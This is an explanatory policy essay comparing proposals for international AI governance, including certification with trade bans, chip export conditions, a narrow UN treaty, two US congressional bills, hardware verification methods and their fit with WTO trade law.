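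Governments have moved more slowly on licensing than Trager and colleagues expected. They thought leading AI states would probably adopt licences, or something close to them, in the coming years. The EU's rules for large models do not require a licence to train one. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary process for showing frontier models to the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The United States would therefore probably fail the IAIO's test if it applied today.

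### Enforcement as a condition of certification

International agreements often go unenforced because punishing a violator is costly. A country that imposes sanctions loses trade, while every other member shares the benefit of a stronger agreement, so each would rather leave the job to someone else. Trager and colleagues offer an optional rule meant to reverse this. To obtain certification, a country would have to write the trade bans into its own law in advance. The rule would then work as follows:

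1. The IAIO withdraws certification from a country that has stopped meeting the standards.
2. The bans already in every member's law now apply to that country, and no government has to decide to punish it.
3. A member that wants to keep trading with it must change its own law.
4. That change costs the member its own certification, so the remaining members have to restrict trade with it as well.
5. The member can escape this only if enough others change their laws at the same time.

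Enforcement normally requires governments to act together, but under this rule it would happen unless they acted together to avoid it. That raises p in the compliance formula, which is the chance that a country that breaks the rules loses its trade. Trager and colleagues report that a similar requirement has worked well in parts of maritime regulation.

Politics could still influence the decision that a country has failed, because members who fear losing a large market could press the IAIO not to make it. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO's board might reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for advanced nuclear states. Reserved seats might persuade those states to join, but would also let them help judge themselves and one another. A member could also keep the bans in its law but tell its customs service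 to enforce them loosely.

Trager and colleagues warn that governments would need more political will to set up this stronger agreement than one that only asked members to pass trade bans. They also warn that if a key state left, it could start a cascade that reduced the agreement to the weaker version or ended it.

### A cascade in three markets

Suppose three countries, A, B and C, form such a regime. Companies from each of the other two earn $10 billion a year in A's market, $6 billion in B's and $2 billion in C's. Following the standards costs each country $5 billion a year in slower product releases and regulators' budgets. A country that leaves saves this $5 billion but loses its companies' sales in every market that still enforces the ban.

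| Country | Yearly loss from leaving while the other two enforce | Yearly loss from leaving once A has left |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 billion + $2 billion = $8 billion | Not applicable |
| B | $10 billion + $2 billion = $12 billion | $2 billion |
| C | $10 billion + $6 billion = $16 billion | $6 billion, or nothing once B has left too |

While all three enforce the ban, each would lose more than $5 billion by leaving, so all of them stay. Then a new government in A decides that the standards cost it $9 billion a year, more than the $8 billion it would lose, and leaves. A no longer bans anyone's products, so companies from B can sell there whether or not B has a certificate. By leaving, B would now lose only its $2 billion of sales in C, less than the $5 billion it would save, so it leaves too. C would have stayed to keep selling in B, but now that B has left, C has no sales to lose by leaving.

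The regime needs both A and B but could survive the loss of C. Without C, A would still risk $6 billion by leaving and B would risk $10 billion. Without B, A would risk only $2 billion, which is too little to hold the regime together.

The regime would last longer if its members wanted the standards for their own sake. If B and C each thought the safety benefits were worth $4 billion a year, the net cost would fall to $1 billion, and both would stay after A left. But the regime would then consist of countries that already wanted most of what it required, which is the sort of shallow agreement Downs and colleagues warned about.

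In practice, the United States is the most likely A. It is a huge market and its companies design most of the world's AI chips, so its departure would also remove much of the threat to withhold chips. It could use those chips to press other members to leave.

### Chips only for countries with approved rules

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would rely only on chip export controls, without import bans. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would write safeguards for frontier AI and monitor whether countries followed them. Countries that make advanced chips would refuse to export large quantities to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes this condition from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which places restrictions on nuclear exports to countries that do not follow the IAEA's safeguards.

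The agreement would need far fewer countries to enforce it than the IAIO would, because few countries control the chip supply chain. Their officials would look for chips instead of trying to determine which AI had helped design a product. The relevant chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A country could not easily stockpile them before breaking the rules, because newer chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

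Belfield would build the agreement in four stages. First, chipmakers and large cloud companies would tell a registry who owns each advanced chip. The registry could begin with only six companies reporting. Second, auditors would check the registry at random. Third, chips would carry security features, such as a way to confirm their location. Fourth, suppliers would withhold chips from countries that had not joined the agency. Until that last stage, the scheme would put no more pressure on a country's AI laws than ordinary export controls do.

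Belfield raises three objections to his own plan. It would encourage smuggling and homegrown chip industries. It could seem as unfair as the NPT, which lets a few states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest, and importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent it. It might also antagonise China. He answers the last objection by arguing that export controls already cut China off, while the agreement would offer a way back. That answer is weaker now, because the United States has since approved sales of some advanced chips to China and Beijing has kept most of them out of the mainland.

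The comparison with the NPT also shows that the agreement would bind the United States least. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory deny the United States chips or chipmaking machines, but both depend on it for their security. The agreement would press Malaysia or the UAE to regulate frontier developers, but the United States, which has the most important ones, would remain largely free to decide how to regulate them.

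### A narrow treaty with access in return

Stauffacher, in his 2026 plan for ICT4Peace, tries to win states over by asking less of them and offering them more. He models the plan on banking, where governments responded to the 2008 financial crisis by agreeing on stricter standards for banks whose failure could endanger the whole system, and left most other rules to each country.

His binding treaty would likewise cover only extreme risks that cross borders: loss of human control over the most advanced systems, and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply to models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also showed abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on test methods and incident reports, and would keep full discretion over everything else, including content, data and industrial policy.

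In return, countries without frontier developers would get shared regional computing centres, open models funded by development banks as public goods, and help adapting open models to their own languages and needs. Stauffacher argues that most states will otherwise see the treaty as an attempt by the leading countries to stop others from catching up. Under the NPT, the nuclear powers made a similar promise to share peaceful nuclear technology, and many developing countries believe they did not keep it. He therefore wants the help to be funded and to arrive early.

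Access is a good reason to sign, but it gives the other members less leverage over a country that later breaks the rules. They could shut it out of a regional computing centre or stop its development finance, but they could not take back an open model, which anyone can download whether or not their government has signed. The leading AI states need none of this help, so their reason for accepting the treaty would have to be fear of the same disasters. Stauffacher thinks rivals could agree on rules that apply to every model of a given ability, whoever built it. That is plausible for a narrow treaty, but it depends on what those governments already want.

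### Two bills in Congress

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed new safeguards. It would also ban the export of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI use to any country without "comparable" laws.

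Those laws go far beyond frontier safety. They would require the government to approve AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, and spread the industry's wealth more widely. Local communities could reject data centres, which would have to create union jobs and could not raise household electricity bills or receive subsidies. Malaysia might have to rewrite much of its labour, energy and planning law to keep importing American chips for Johor.

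The bill does not define "comparable", set up a certifying body or give other countries time to adapt. Its export ban would begin on the day it became law, possibly before the United States had passed the same safeguards itself. Few if any countries would qualify immediately. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not require union jobs at data centres.

The second bill, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would also make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, work with allies and measures such as export controls. The summary does not mention a test of other countries' laws. Under such a policy, a president could use export controls to apply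 such a test, but would not have to.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Fortune (2026) judged in March that the moratorium was unlikely to advance in either house, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the later bill as unlikely to pass. Both articles appeared before the Democrats won control of Congress, but bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and Trump could veto them if they passed.

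| Proposal | Who would judge a country | What the country could lose | What it would have to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | The organisation's inspectors | Sales of products that involve AI, and possibly its chip supply | Frontier models, their developers and large data centres |
| Secure Chips Agreement | An international AI agency | Large shipments of advanced chips | Frontier AI, under the agency's safeguards |
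| ICT4Peace plan | To be negotiated at the UN | Shared computing and development finance | Extreme risks from the largest models |
| Data centre moratorium bill | Presumably the US Commerce Department | Hardware under US export controls | AI products, jobs, wealth and the local effects of data centres |

### Models that cross borders and need fewer chips

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that governments find software harder to control than physical goods. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, for example, but not a download. Open-weight models are the hardest to control because nobody can recall them after release. Ansari points out that users can also remove or forge the records of where these models came from.

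A hospital, bank or other regulated company in a certified country would probably still obey an import ban if its regulator could fine it for using an uncertified model. But a developer that gives its model away may earn little from such customers, so the ban would cost its home country less than it would cost a country whose developers sell subscriptions.

Tracing AI through a supply chain would be harder still. An importer of car parts would need to know which models its suppliers' engineers had used, and which models those suppliers' own suppliers had used. Timber certifiers face a similar problem because responsibly harvested wood looks like any other wood, so they certify each company that trades it. If companies use AI in almost all their design and office work, the ban would cover nearly everything that an uncertified country exports. A ban that broad would be a severe threat in principle,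 but its breadth might make members hesitate to enforce it.

The threat to withhold chips avoids the tracing problem, but it weakens as training requires less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years a country with 1,000 chips could train a model that once required 32,000. Distilling a stronger model can reduce the computation further. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained fairly small models on machines spread across continents, which would make training harder to spot, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the frontier.

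Belfield concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if large training runs stopped being necessary. For now, a country still needs large numbers of chips to lead in AI or to serve millions of users. But Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier despite the chip controls. Denying a country chips therefore seems more likely to delay its AI development and limit its scale than to prevent it from gaining dangerous capabilities.

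### How well inspectors could check

Ansari assessed 20 technical methods for governing AI hardware and found that those an international treaty most needs are the least developed.

| Method | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Show who rented how many chips, and for how long | Usable now, but misses companies' own machines |
| Electricity monitoring | Reveal a large computing site | Usable now as a rough guide |
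| Chip registry | Record who owns each advanced chip | Near term |
| Meters inside chips | Count the computation each chip performs | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Confirm what a developer did without exposing its secrets | Needs research and development |
| Shared cryptographic control | Let a large training run start only if several parties approve | Speculative |

Software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy when the data centre's operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to hide training. The EU relies on developers to report how much computation they use for training, as the United States did under an order that Trump has since revoked.

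Meters inside chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip companies had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the meters would be in place between late 2031 and early 2034. By then more countries may be making advanced chips, and today's suppliers may no longer be able to insist on meters.

Ansari argues that it may be enough for tampering with the meters to leave traces that inspectors can find, because a government with a specialised laboratory could alter a few chips but could hardly alter thousands one by one. He considers a secret flaw inserted at the factory more dangerous, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

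The IAIO could also start certifying countries without such technology, by examining AI regulators' laws, staff and records, much as the FAA does with aviation authorities. These examinations would catch a government with a weak regulator, but would be much less likely to catch a capable government that was helping its leading developer hide a training run.

### Rivals who refuse inspection

Trager and colleagues propose that each country's own regulator examine its developers, partly because leading states would never let an international body see their companies' methods. The International AI Organization (IAIO) would inspect the regulators and receive as few technical secrets as possible. But it would need some knowledge of the latest methods to set sensible standards, and states might withhold that knowledge.

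The history of arms control supports their caution. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed Cold War agreements, and that the IAEA took 13 years after its founding to settle its model inspection agreement. In the 1990s, the US pharmaceutical industry also lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets.

Belfield expects his proposed agency to begin with US allies and without China. That would be easier to set up, but it would leave out one of the two countries whose choices matter most. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is key to their proposal because the two governments do not trust each other. The AI talks that Trump and Xi began in 2026 fall far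 short of such an agreement.

The IAIO would also cover only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds under its own direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. A government that wanted to avoid inspection could therefore move its most advanced project into a defence ministry and keep its certificate.

### Countries that would have little say

Many poorer countries have neither frontier developers nor large data centres, and they could see certification as another set of rules that rich states wrote for them. Ansari cites research that divides such countries into a "Compute South", which is less able to shape how AI develops, and a "Compute Desert", which has little prospect of influencing AI through control over computing power.

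Trager and colleagues propose giving these countries seats on the board, shared AI technology and use of the monitoring service, which would spare them the cost of building a regulator. Aviation has a precedent for practical help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

Help with compliance would not settle the complaint about power. A small state that let the IAIO monitor its companies might keep its trade, but it would accept closer outside supervision than the United States or China would. A country with no frontier developer, however, would have little to change, so certification might involve mostly paperwork. The states with the most at stake would be those, such as the UAE, that can afford to build a frontier industry but depend on others for chips.

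### Whether trade law allows the bans

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the World Trade Organization's main treaty on goods. It generally forbids members from banning imports or exports, or treating one member's goods worse than another's. Two of its exceptions could cover AI. Article XX allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Article XXI lets a government take certain actions it considers necessary for its essential security.

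In an appendix, Trager and colleagues conclude that their trade bans would probably be lawful. Under Article XX, WTO judges would weigh the importance of a ban's goal, how much the ban contributes to it, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. The goal of preventing disasters would count heavily in the ban's favour. The standards' international origin would also help, because WTO rules on technical standards favour international standards over national ones. The moratorium bill would be harder to defend on these grounds, because requiring union jobs abroad does little to protect people from dangerous AI.

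The other parts of the test are harder. If uncertified models spread by download anyway, a ban on goods may contribute little to safety. Certifying individual companies is also an obvious milder measure. A careful developer in an uncertified country could meet every standard and still lose its foreign customers because of its government's failings.

The WTO's appeals judges dealt with a similar problem in 1998. The United States had banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The judges accepted that the United States could attach such conditions to imports, but ruled against the way it applied them, partly because it excluded shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods in uncertified countries. In 2001 they upheld a more flexible version. An AI ban would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it exempted compliant companies in uncertified countries.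 But the exemption would also weaken the ban, since a government would feel less pressure to change its laws if its best companies could keep trading anyway.

Article XXI is a better fit for refusing to supply chips, because governments already treat advanced chips as a security matter. Trager and colleagues emphasise that the article lets the government concerned judge what is necessary. However, in a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that it could review whether there was really an emergency in international relations, one of the situations the article covers. A general worry about future AI might not qualify as such an emergency.

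These limits matter less than they once did because the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019. A government that loses a case can now block the ruling by appealing it. Trade law is therefore more likely to influence how careful governments design an AI ban than to stop the government of a large market from imposing one.
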